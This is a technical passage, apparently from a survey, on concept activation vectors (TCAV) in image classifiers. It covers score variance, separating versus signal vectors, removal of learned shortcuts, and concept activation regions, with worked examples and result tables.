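The sensitivity S is a dot product with the vector, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score doesn't necessarily fall this way, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Some inputs may have a true sensitivity of zero, meaning that S would be zero with unlimited random pictures. For these inputs, the sign of S keeps changing from run to run, however many random pictures the analyst uses.

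Suppose the estimated S for one zebra picture follows a normal distribution with mean μ, the true sensitivity, and variance 1/N. The table shows how often the estimate is positive.

| N | Standard deviation of S | Positive votes if μ = 0 | Positive votes if μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 50% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50% | nearly 100% |

When μ = 0, the estimate is a hundred times more precise in the bottom row than in the top row, but it still falls above zero half the time. The variance of the vote is therefore 1/4 at every N, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. When μ = 0.01, the vote settles, but only after a very large number of pictures.

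Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is at or near zero "borderline points". Because all the inputs in a class share one concept vector, these sensitivities tend to change sign together, so the changes don't cancel out. If a fifth of the zebra images switch from negative to positive at once, the score rises by 0.2.

The score varies most at layers from which the logit is linear, because all the votes flip together there. Aslam and colleagues report what looks like an example from testing the concept "necktie" on an Inception network that sorts faces into blonde and non-blonde. Only an averaging step and a linear layer follow the network's last block. At that block, support vector machines gave an average score of 0.533 for the non-blonde class, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen runs with a score of 1 and fourteen with a score of 0 would produce these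 figures. Someone who saw only the average would think every run had found almost no effect.

It is less clear how often this happens at earlier layers. Wenkmann and Garreau write that in most settings the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as N grew. But in their fitted curve for logistic regression at the ResNet-50 layer in the first table, the standard deviation falls from about 0.07 at N = 10 to 0.04 at N = 300, close to its floor. For the difference of means on film reviews, one of the two fitted curves has practically no floor. A sensitivity of exactly zero is probably rare in a deep network, so some of the plateaus may come from inputs whose sensitivity is only close to zero, and these would settle with many more pictures.

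### Splitting a fixed budget

The average score of s independent runs has 1/s the variance of a single run's score, even if each run is as random as a coin flip. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs. For a stable vector, which an analyst might need to edit a network's activations, they recommend using the difference of means with as many random pictures as possible in one run. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the pictures among several runs of modest size and averaging the results. Doubling the number of runs multiplied the computing time by about 1.5 in their experiments.

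Schnoor and colleagues object to this splitting. If the total number of examples is fixed, each of the s vectors gets only 1/s of them, so each is noisier and gives the wrong sign more often. These errors pull the average towards 0.5. The next table applies their model to one input with 400 examples in total, where the variance of S is 1 divided by the number of examples in a run.

| Runs × examples per run | Average score, μ = 0.1 | Standard deviation, μ = 0.1 | Average score, μ = 0 | Standard deviation, μ = 0 |
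|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 400 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 100 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 × 25 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Splitting the budget into four runs reduces the variation for the neutral input and does no harm. For the input with a positive sensitivity, splitting moves the average away from 1 and makes it more variable.

The objection matters less when random pictures are plentiful, because the analyst can add runs without using fewer pictures in each. The average still depends on the number of pictures per run. In this example, runs of 25 pictures average 0.69 and runs of 100 average 0.84, no matter how many runs the analyst performs. Published averages are therefore hard to compare unless they come from runs with the same number of pictures.

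### Replacing the vote with a probability

α-TCAV uses the whole budget for one vector and replaces each vote with the smooth score Φ(αS). Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of α. Both depend on τ, the standard deviation of S for the given input when the analyst redraws the example pictures.

For a difference of means, τ is easy to estimate. The analyst takes the dot product of the input's gradient with each example picture's activations, then calculates the variance of these products separately for the random and concept pictures. τ² is the sum of the two variances, each divided by the number of pictures in its group. With 100 pictures in each group and a variance of 2 in both, τ² = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 and τ = 0.2. If the estimated sensitivity is also 0.2, ordinary TCAV counts this input as fully as any other positive one.

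Setting α = 1/τ gives Φ(0.2/0.2) = Φ(1), or about 0.84. This is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive if S is normally distributed around the true value with a known variance and the analyst considered all values equally plausible beforehand.

Setting α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)) imitates the average of s split runs. For s = 5 the score is Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. Under the same normal model, this score has the same expected value as that average and no larger variance. When the true sensitivity is zero, its variance is about a third lower. Schnoor and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the score of a whole class. Their guarantee requires that the vectors from the s runs are independent and normally distributed with a known covariance, and that they average to the vector from the full budget. A difference of means meets these conditions if the activations are normally distributed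 and the runs are equal in size. A support vector machine generally doesn't, because the average of several fitted boundaries is not the boundary fitted to all the data.

Neither setting makes the score converge when the true sensitivity is zero. As N grows, S shrinks towards zero, but α grows at the same rate, so αS varies as much as before. With α = 1/τ, the score equals 1 minus a one-sided p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when there is no effect. The score's standard deviation is therefore 0.29 at every N, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary vote. A fixed α would make the score converge to 0.5, but the analyst would need some other reason for choosing its value.

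Schnoor and colleagues tested both settings on photographs of birds, using ten visible attributes as concepts and ten species as classes. They trained three networks, used budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples, and redrew the examples 250 times in each case. The setting that imitates split runs was a close match for the average of five such runs and had the lowest variance of all the methods, while ordinary TCAV had the highest. The variance fell as the budget grew for every method, including ordinary TCAV, so neutral inputs did not dominate these classes. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, which suggests that analysts who only want to know which concepts matter most would gain little from the smoothing.

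### Faster vectors and a substitute layer

Repeated runs take a long time when a layer has hundreds of thousands of activations. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a classifier. Its vector points from the average of all the example pictures to the average of the concept pictures, which is the same direction as the difference of means. Computing this vector was on average 46 times faster, and up to 64 times faster, than computing one with a support vector machine. For ResNet-50, one vector took 1.1 seconds instead of 135.

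FastCAV was also more stable than the support vector machine. When each method was fitted with 30 different sets of random pictures, the average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was between 0.60 and 0.83 for FastCAV, depending on the network, and between 0.22 and 0.45 for the support vector machine. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Both methods separated concept pictures from random ones about equally well.

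Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV and a support vector machine give the same vector under strong conditions. The two groups of activations must be the same size and normally distributed, with the same spread in every direction, and the layer must have so many dimensions that nearly every example helps determine the support vector machine's boundary. In their experiments, the similarity between the two methods' vectors was 0.81 to 0.90, so FastCAV is a close but not exact substitute.

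Computing the concept vector faster doesn't shorten the second step, in which TCAV computes a gradient for every picture of the class. Aslam and colleagues avoid this step by using the averaging layer near the output instead of the layers just before it, which reduced the running time by 13% to 32% in their tests.

Some of the reported agreement between the averaging layer and the earlier layers follows from algebra. In ResNet-50 and Inception, the last block feeds directly into the averaging layer. Averaging over image positions and subtracting the group means give the same result in either order. If the concept vector is a difference of means and both layers use the same example pictures, the sensitivity therefore has the same sign at both. Apart from differences in sampling, the two layers had to agree perfectly, and the measured agreement was 1.000 on three of the four image datasets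 and about 0.96 on the fourth.

Agreement was less dependable where nonlinear steps come between the layers. It was only 0.20 at the layer nearest the output for a DenseNet trained on faces, and it fell to 0.24 five layers back for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Aslam and colleagues recommend support vector machines for ImageNet, where they usually gave better agreement, but this makes the score less stable than using the difference of means. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its average standard deviation was 0.134 with support vector machines and 0.047 with differences of means.

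Even an agreement of 0.75 can be uninformative, because a substitute that always returns 0.5 reaches it when the scores at an earlier layer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The averaging layer can also hide differences between concepts. If two concepts score 0.6 and 0.95 at the earlier layer but both score 1 at the averaging layer, the agreement is 0.775 even though the difference between them is lost. The averaging-layer score can indicate whether a concept tends to raise or lower the logit near the output, but it is a poor basis for ranking concepts.

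### Reproducible scores for the wrong concept

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trains directly for agreement between layers. It combines a concept's vectors from all layers into one and penalizes differences between the layers' TCAV scores during training. For "dotted" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, while the average score fell from 0.463 to 0.373. Any constant score would satisfy this penalty, whether or not it was correct. A second penalty keeps the result close to the original vectors, but it also preserves any unwanted properties they encode. If the network does use dots differently at different layers, the method hides that difference too.

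Stability across random sets has a similar limit. As N grows, a difference of means approaches the average concept picture minus the average of the whole collection the analyst draws random pictures from. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that this collection is chosen rather arbitrarily and can strongly affect the vector. All the runs share the collection as well as the concept pictures, so this adds to the problem of the striped garments.

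*ICON decomposition* (2026) treats instability and the influence of correlated concepts on a concept's score as separate problems. The bird experiment shows why solving one doesn't solve the other. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector fitted to all the pictures may partly represent those species. Schnoor and colleagues also compared the scores with a reference vector that gave each species equal weight. As the budget grew, the variance of the scores fell, but for some of the smoothed methods the error relative to this reference rose slightly. The larger budget had reduced the random errors but not the difference between the two vectors.

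The necktie test raises the same difficulty. When Aslam and colleagues computed the concept vector as a difference of means, they got a score of exactly 1 for the non-blonde class, with a standard deviation of 0, at all fifteen layers they tested in three networks. They take this as evidence that the vector captures "necktie", but they fitted it to faces with and without neckties, and most people who wear neckties are men. If the networks associate blonde hair with women, a vector that mainly represents "man" could produce the same perfect score in every run.

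## The direction that separates a concept and the direction that adds it

TCAV treats a small step along the "striped" vector as a substitute for adding stripes to a picture. But the vector comes from a classifier trained to tell striped pictures from random ones, and the direction that best separates them may be a poor direction for adding stripes. More examples don't fix this, because sampling error isn't the cause.

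*Navigating Neural Space*, by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, compares the two directions and measures how the choice between them affects TCAV scores. The distinction comes from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a classifier's weights also reflect activity unrelated to the signal of interest.

### Two regressions

Let t be 1 for a picture with the concept and 0 for a picture without it, and let a be the picture's activations. One regression predicts the label from the activations. It chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimise the sum over all pictures of

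(t − w · a − b)²

The literature calls the resulting separating vector w a "filter". Logistic regression and support vector machines penalise errors differently but have the same aim.

Let d be the average activations with the concept minus the average without it, and let p be the share of pictures with the concept. Setting the derivative to zero gives C w = p(1 − p) d, where C is the covariance matrix of all the activations. C is the sum of the covariance within the two groups, Σ, and a part due to the difference between their averages, p(1 − p) d dᵀ. Moving the second part to the right-hand side gives Σ w = p(1 − p)(1 − d · w) d. The factor in front of d is a number, so w points in the direction Σ⁻¹d.

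The other regression predicts the activations from the label. It chooses a vector v and a constant vector c to minimise the sum of

‖a − t v − c‖²

This splits into a separate regression for each neuron. Each solution is the covariance of the neuron's activation with t, divided by the variance of t. The covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the neuron's average activations with and without the concept, and the variance is p(1 − p), so v = d. For example, if a neuron's activations are 3 and 5 for two pictures with the concept and 1 and 1 for two without, the covariance is 0.75 and the variance is 0.25. Their ratio is 3, which equals the difference between the averages, 4 − 1. The vector v is the signal vector, or "pattern". For yes-or-no labels, it is the difference of means that gave the most stable scores in the experiments on random variation.

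The separating vector is therefore the signal vector multiplied by Σ⁻¹. The two vectors point in the same direction if the activations vary equally in every direction within the groups. Otherwise, their directions usually differ.

### Two neurons and a reversed score

Suppose one neuron responds to stripes and to bright light, while a second responds only to bright light. Stripes raise the first neuron's average by 1 and leave the second's unchanged, so the signal vector is (1, 0). Within each group, both neurons have a variance of 1, and because brightness affects both, their correlation is 0.8. Then

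Σ⁻¹d = (1/0.36) × (1, −0.8)

and the separating vector is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the signal vector.

The second neuron gets a negative weight even though stripes don't affect it, because subtracting 0.8 times its activation cancels much of the effect of brightness on the first neuron. Stripes still raise the total by 1, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. If the groups are equally large and the activations are normally distributed, a boundary halfway between the averages sorts 80% of pictures correctly with the separating vector and 69% with the signal vector.

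Suppose the zebra logit is 0.5a1 + a2, so its gradient is (0.5, 1). Adding stripes raises a1 by 1 and therefore the logit by 0.5, which matches the signal vector's S = 0.5. The separating vector gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, or about −0.23 after scaling the vector to length 1. Because the logit is linear, its gradient is the same for every input, so the TCAV score is 1 with the signal vector and 0 with the separating vector. An analyst who used the classifier's weights would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the zebra logit, and would get the same result in every run.

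Pahde and colleagues prove that this is a general tendency. In their two-neuron model, the variance is smallest when the second weight equals the negative of the neurons' covariance divided by the second neuron's variance, which is −0.8 here. If two vectors have the same difference between group averages, the one with less variance gives logistic regression a better expected fit. It also gives a support vector machine a wider expected margin, provided the machine can separate the groups perfectly and the sample is large enough.

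Differences in scale between neurons can also turn the separating vector away from the signal vector, even without correlated noise. Suppose a concept raises two independent neurons by 1 each and both have a variance of 1. Both methods give the direction (1, 1). If the first neuron's activations were ten times as large, the signal vector would become (10, 1). The separating vector would become (0.1, 1), because a classifier without a penalty on its weights can make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight on that neuron. The two vectors would then be 79 degrees apart. Rescaling the activations before fitting solves this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip that step.

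Many classifiers penalise large weights, which pulls the separating vector towards the signal vector. In a ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, Σ⁻¹ becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. In the stripes example, the angle between the vectors falls from 39 degrees to 22 when λ = 1 and to 5 when λ = 9. Two analysts with the same pictures can therefore get different vectors, and even scores of opposite sign, if their software uses different default penalties.

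### Adding the concept to a picture

Kim and colleagues never checked whether adding a concept to a picture moves its activations along the concept vector. Pahde and colleagues did, using three image collections in which they controlled the concept:

- **Skin lesions:** The network sorts 25,331 photographs into eight diagnoses. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- **Bone age:** The network sorts 12,611 X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
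- **FunnyBirds:** The network sorts computer-generated birds into ten classes. One part defines each class, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts are random.

They fine-tuned several families of convolutional networks, including VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each test, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. The true direction for a pair is f_l(x with the concept) − f_l(x without it). For the birds, they made the image without the concept by replacing the defining part with a random alternative, so the direction describes swapping one beak or wing for another.

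The signal vector had a higher average cosine similarity with the true directions than the separating vector did at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and in all three collections. But the separating vector was better at telling images with the concept from images without it. The other convolutional networks showed the same trade-off. Rescaling the activations brought the separating vectors closer to the true direction, but the signal vector was still closer. When Pahde and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the timestamp examples, the separating vectors quickly became less accurate, while the signal vector remained accurate.

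These tests suit the signal vector unusually well. If a researcher stamps a random selection of melanoma images, the stamped and unstamped images differ on average only in the stamp. The difference of means then estimates the average true shift, just as the difference between groups in a randomised drug trial estimates the drug's average effect. Stripes aren't randomly assigned to images, so a difference of means for "striped" can also point towards "made of cloth", as with the striped garments.

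### Scores for birds that leave the network no choice

The birds also provide a test of the TCAV score. Only one part of each bird predicts its class, so a network that classifies the birds well must use that part, and the part's score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues measured the score's distance from 0.5 and averaged it over the ten classes. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the signal vectors gave the largest possible average distance, 0.5, while the separating vectors gave a smaller one.

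Most of the classifiers behind those separating vectors sorted more than 90% of new images correctly. High accuracy therefore shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but not that the weight vector points in the direction the concept moves them. Maps of the sensitivity at each image position suggest what went wrong. For some birds identified by their wings, VGG16 had positive sensitivity on the wing, but scattered negative values elsewhere made the total negative.

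In ResNet18, every kind of vector got a perfect result. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity that is spread over the whole image. If they read the activations at the end of the last block, a simpler explanation is that the logit is linear there, so any single vector must score 0 or 1, and both are 0.5 from neutral. The measure also ignores whether a score is above or below neutral, so a vector that pointed the wrong way for every bird would count as perfect. The VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 results are more informative, but they too show only that the signal vectors gave consistent signs.

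### Removing a learned shortcut

If a network has learned to diagnose melanoma from a timestamp, an engineer can use the timestamp's concept vector to remove that dependence. One method, RR-ClArC, continues training with a penalty equal to the squared sensitivity, (∇h_{l,k}(a) · v_C)². If the vector points in the wrong direction, training suppresses the wrong sensitivity, and the network can keep relying on the timestamp.

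Pahde and colleagues applied this method with a signal vector and with separating vectors from four kinds of linear model. They then tested the networks on images that all contained the artefact, so the shortcut was useless. The table shows the accuracy on these images and, for the separating vectors, includes only the best of the four in each case.

| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Best separating vector | Signal vector |
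|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG16, timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision Transformer, brightness | 38% | 62% | 61% |
| Vision Transformer, timestamp | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The large gain for VGG16 with timestamps is an exception. In most other rows the signal vector is ahead by five points or less, and for the Vision Transformer there is practically no difference. Using the signal vector also avoids having to try four classifiers and tune each one. With it, accuracy on images without the artefact stayed within two points of the uncorrected network in all eight cases, but with the support vector machine's vector, VGG16's accuracy on normal X-rays fell from 78% to 69%.

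The choice of vector hardly affected accuracy for a natural artefact, the band-aids visible in some skin photographs. The band-aids had not misled most of the networks much. In VGG16, however, the signal vector reduced the share of the prediction that a saliency method attributed to the band-aid from 51% to 31%, while the best separating vector reduced it to 43%.

An earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space* includes results for ResNet18 that are less favourable to the signal vector and are missing from the final version's main table. On brightened X-rays, the signal vector raised accuracy from 48% to 67%, but a logistic regression vector raised it to 74%. On stamped skin images, the signal vector did best, with 73% against 60%, but it reduced accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. The paper's suggested explanation for the X-ray result is that other useful signals were correlated with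 the artefact's direction.

### The reproduction with eight examples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested such corrections under harsher conditions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on nine datasets. Eight of these were two versions each of four image collections, and had only 8 training images and 2 validation images for every rare combination of class and shortcut. In one version of the smiling-faces task, for example, 98% of smiling people had a bold watermark in the corner and 98% of the others had a faint one. The ninth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, was larger and had a natural shortcut, the size of the follicle.

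They tried RR-ClArC and an older method, P-ClArC, which inserts a step into the network that replaces the activations a with

a − v_C (v_C · (a − z))

where v_C has length 1 and z is the average of the activations without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along v_C, so the later layers can't use it.

In the stripes example, projecting out the signal vector (1, 0) leaves only the second neuron varying, and that neuron has the same distribution with and without stripes. If the separating vector is projected out instead, a new linear classifier could still detect stripes with 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. However, removing the signal vector also removes everything else the first neuron encodes, and P-ClArC does this to every image, including those without the shortcut.

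Delzer and Bender found that signal vectors usually worked better than support vector machine vectors in P-ClArC, though they don't report a full comparison. For the follicle images, they chose a support vector machine vector based on the validation set. It gave 76.6% accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, while a signal vector with the same settings would have given 81.1%.

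Averaged over all nine datasets, this accuracy was 65% for the uncorrected networks, 75% with P-ClArC and 79% with RR-ClArC. It was 84% with counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses no concept vector. That method generates altered images that change the network's prediction, uses a teacher to check whether the class really changed, and retrains the network on the images where it didn't. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, so the method had help that the others lacked.

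RR-ClArC was also unreliable. Small changes to its settings could change the results drastically, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. In a second round, Delzer and Bender found the shortcut labels by clustering saliency maps instead of using the true labels. RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles then fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. P-ClArC improved every network it was tried on, with either kind of label. Evidently, a correction needs more than a good vector. When a rare group has only two validation images, an engineer can hardly tell whether a correction worked or the result was due to chance.

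### Reading a concept and changing it

Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that the separating vector is better for detecting a concept in a picture. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which calculates a value for each concept and then predicts the class from those values alone. Such a model needs accurate values, and its final step can adjust to a vector that points in an odd direction. The signal vector is better suited to TCAV, to removing a shortcut and to adding a concept to the activations, because the direction of the step matters more for these uses.

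An analyst who has a separating vector from a least-squares regression can recover the signal vector's direction by multiplying it by Σ. In the stripes example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along (1, 0). With 100,000 activations, Σ has ten billion entries, so calculating the difference of means is much easier.

The signal vector is unaffected by unrelated variation only if that variation is equally common with and without the concept. The watermarked faces don't meet this condition. Suppose a bold watermark adds (1, 0) to the activations and a smile adds (0, 1). If 98% of the people in the watermarked group are smiling and 2% in the other group are, the difference of means is (1, 0.96). This "watermark" vector represents smiles almost as strongly as watermarks, so removing it would damage the network's ability to recognise smiles. A separating vector can be closer to the watermark's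 true direction. If each neuron also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the least-squares vector is proportional to (1, 0.32), which is 18 degrees from that direction, compared with 44 for the difference of means.

Delzer and Bender recommend taking all the examples from one class. If everyone in the examples is smiling, the smile doesn't differ between the two groups being compared, so the difference of means is (1, 0) again. This works when the analyst knows which other feature to hold constant and has enough examples of the rare combination, but for "striped" there is no list of features to hold constant.

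The regression behind the signal vector also assumes that the concept shifts every picture's activations by the same v, apart from noise. This may be nearly true of a printed timestamp. It probably isn't true of gender, the shortcut in a task about blond hair, because gender shows in beards, make-up, hairstyles and the shape of the face. On the two versions of that task, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 points, while counterfactual knowledge distillation improved it by 6 and 11 points. The tiny number of examples may partly explain this. But if a concept shifts the activations of half the pictures by (1, 1) and those of the other half by (1, −1), the signal vector is (1, 0), which doesn't match the shift in any picture, however many examples there are.

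## Concepts that do not lie along a straight line

TCAV assumes that one direction in a layer represents the concept for every picture, which fails if adding stripes moves the activations of different pictures in different directions. It also assumes that a gradient captures the concept's effect on the output, which treats the rest of the network, h_{l,k}, as linear around each picture. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A concept can lie along a straight line in the layer while the logit rises and then levels off along that line. The logit can also be an exactly linear function of the layer's activations when the concept's direction varies from picture to picture.

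### Stripes on the corners of a square

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, see no reason to expect concepts to lie along a straight line, because the network is not trained on concept labels. Their example is a hypothetical classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The layer before its logits has two activations, and the pictures of each animal cluster tightly around one corner of a square.

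| Animal | Activations | Striped | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (0, 0) | yes | −a1 − a2 |
| Zebra | (1, 1) | yes | a1 + a2 − 2 |
| Lion | (0, 1) | no | a2 − a1 − 1 |
| Cow | (1, 0) | no | a1 − a2 − 1 |

At each corner, the correct animal's logit is 0 and the others are −1 or −2, so the network classifies every animal correctly. A straight line can also separate any one animal from the other three. For example, only zebras lie beyond the line a1 + a2 = 1.5.

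No straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Otherwise, w · a + b could be positive for tigers and zebras and negative for lions and cows. But the tiger and zebra values add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the lion and cow values, so the same sum would have to be both positive and negative. The difference of means fails too, because both groups average (0.5, 0.5) and the difference is zero. Adding stripes moves the activations by (0, −1) from a lion to a tiger, but by (0, 1) from a cow to a zebra.

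With real pictures the difference would be slightly off zero by chance, and TCAV would scale it to length 1 as it does any other vector. For any resulting v_C, the tiger logit's sensitivity would be −(v1 + v2) and the zebra logit's would be v1 + v2. Unless both were zero, TCAV would therefore indicate that stripes raise one of these logits and lower the other.

The analyst's only warning would be the classifier's accuracy, which can't exceed 75% here. Schmalwasser and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating poor separation as evidence that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. But the sign of (1 − 2a1)(1 − 2a2) distinguishes striped from plain animals without error.

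The square shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. In three dimensions, a flat boundary can split four tight clusters in any way unless their centres lie in one plane, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A flat boundary can separate two groups only if their convex hulls, the smallest convex shapes that contain them, don't touch. On the square the hulls do touch, because the line from tiger to zebra crosses the line from lion to cow. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a direct test for this overlap, which fits a support vector machine that tolerates almost no errors and counts the points it still gets wrong.

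There is also a theoretical reason to expect straight lines in some networks. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that if a model is to handle new combinations of concepts, switching one concept must move the activations by the same vector whatever the other concepts are, and the vectors of different concepts must be perpendicular. In such a model, stripes could not move lions and cows in opposite directions, as they do in the example above. The argument does not apply to a network that only has to name those four animals, because it never has to handle a new combination such as a striped cow.

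### Regions instead of directions

*A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) lists two extensions of TCAV for concepts that no flat boundary separates. One, Adversarial TCAV, pushes the example activations away from the boundary, fits several linear classifiers and averages their weights. The result is still a single direction, so it can't represent the two striped corners. The other, Concept Gradient, lets the direction change from picture to picture.

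Crabbé and van der Schaar give up the single direction too, and represent the concept as a concept activation region. They start with a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are. Their usual choice is

κ(a, a′) = exp(−γ²‖a − a′‖²)

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to those without.

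With γ = 1 and one example per corner, the tiger's closeness is 1 to itself, 0.135 to the zebra and 0.368 to each plain animal. The density at the tiger is therefore (1 + 0.135)/2 − 0.368, or about 0.20. It is also about 0.20 at the zebra, and about −0.20 at the lion and the cow. Far from all the examples the density is close to zero, whereas a linear function becomes more extreme with distance from its boundary.

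Calculating the density requires comparing each new point with every example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which keeps only some of the examples and gives each a weight. The region consists of all points this classifier assigns to the concept, and it can be curved or in several pieces. The TCAR score, their counterpart to the TCAV score, is the fraction of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

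They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), heartbeats from electrocardiograms and photographs of 200 bird species (CUB). The concepts included loops and vertical lines for the digits and wing colours for the birds. Trained on 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it, region classifiers sorted new inputs substantially more accurately than linear ones, especially at deep layers. At the layer before the output, the region classifiers' accuracy averaged 93% for the birds.

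A linear classifier can do poorly on new pictures even if a flat boundary exists, because 400 examples may be too few to find it. Curved boundaries need examples too. On the digits, accuracy kept improving up to about 200 examples of each kind, far more than the 30 pictures that were sometimes enough for Kim and colleagues. One kernel classified the training examples perfectly but did worse on new ones than the kernel above.

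*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) describes another way to represent a concept without a direction. The method records the share of activation that each neuron typically contributes for a concept, then measures how far a new image's shares depart from this profile. The first experiments cover cats, dogs and cars in two image networks. The networks had learned to distinguish these classes, so they are an easier test than stripes.

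### A score that ignores the output

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of each class's inputs that show the concept, according to human labels. The table gives the correlations across all pairs of class and concept, at the layer before the output.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

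"Concept Activation Regions: A Generalized Framework For Concept-Based Explanations" concludes that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. It gives the example of TCAV wrongly linking American crows to yellow wings.

The TCAR score does not depend on h_{l,k}, the part of the network that turns the activations into a logit. Replacing the last layer with random weights could make the network classify every zebra as a cow, but the TCAR score for stripes and zebras would stay the same. The score measures how often the concept is present in a class, not whether it influences the prediction. The reference values also measure presence, so a perfect concept detector would correlate at 1.00 with them in any network, including one whose predictions did not depend on the concept.

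TCAV was designed to measure influence, so a correlation of 0.60 with presence is not necessarily a failure. A network could give yellow wings some weight in the crow logit even though crows don't have them. The choice of layer also put TCAV at a disadvantage. The logits are linear in that layer's activations, so each vector's score would have been 0 or 1 if Crabbé and van der Schaar had used the logits instead of the class probability.

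The paper's appendix defines a sensitivity that does include the output. It replaces v_C with the gradient of the concept density at each point and takes the dot product with the gradient of the class output. On the square, the density's gradient is (−0.23, −0.23) at the tiger and (0.23, 0.23) at the zebra. With the logits above, the sensitivity is 0.47 for each animal's own logit, whereas no single vector could give both the same sign.

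The same gradient is harder to interpret for an animal without stripes. At the lion it is (0.23, −0.23), which points toward the cow. Along that line the density rises from −0.20 to 0 at the halfway point and then falls, so moving the lion along it never makes it striped.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also applied regions to a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men. Their concepts were the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. The classifiers recognised the grades with 90–100% accuracy, and higher grades went with higher predicted mortality. They conclude that the network had discovered the grading system by itself. But the grade is a function of two scores that the network receives as inputs, so the layer may just have preserved those scores. The experiment also provides no evidence for curved regions, because its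 classifiers were linear.

### The gradient of a curved concept

Concept Gradient, the method of Bai and colleagues, takes the output into account from the start. It asks how fast the logit changes as the concept value changes. If the layer had only one activation a, the chain rule would give the answer as the logit's derivative divided by the concept's:

dh/dg = (dh/da) / (dg/da)

With many activations, division no longer works, because many different steps raise the concept value by the same amount. A small step Δa changes the concept value by ∇g · Δa and the logit by ∇h · Δa. The shortest step that raises the concept value by δ is Δa = δ∇g/‖∇g‖². Dividing the resulting change in the logit by δ gives

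CG = ∇h · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²

For several concepts, the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of concept gradients replaces the factor ∇g/‖∇g‖² and serves as an inverse when the matrix has none.

If g is linear, g(a) = w · a + b, its gradient is w everywhere. Then CG = ∇h · w/‖w‖², which is TCAV's sensitivity S divided by the length of w. CG and S therefore have the same sign for every picture and give the same TCAV score. If g is curved, ∇g changes from picture to picture. With g = (1 − 2a1)(1 − 2a2) on the square, ∇g is (−2, −2) at the tiger and (2, 2) at the zebra, and CG is 0.5 for each animal's own logit.

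The extra division can change which concept appears more important. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the output is 10a1 + a2 and the concepts are 100a1 and a2. TCAV's sensitivities are 10 and 1, so the first concept appears more important. But raising the first concept by 1 changes the output by only 0.1, while raising the second by 1 changes it by 1. In their experiments on real images, the division made almost no difference.

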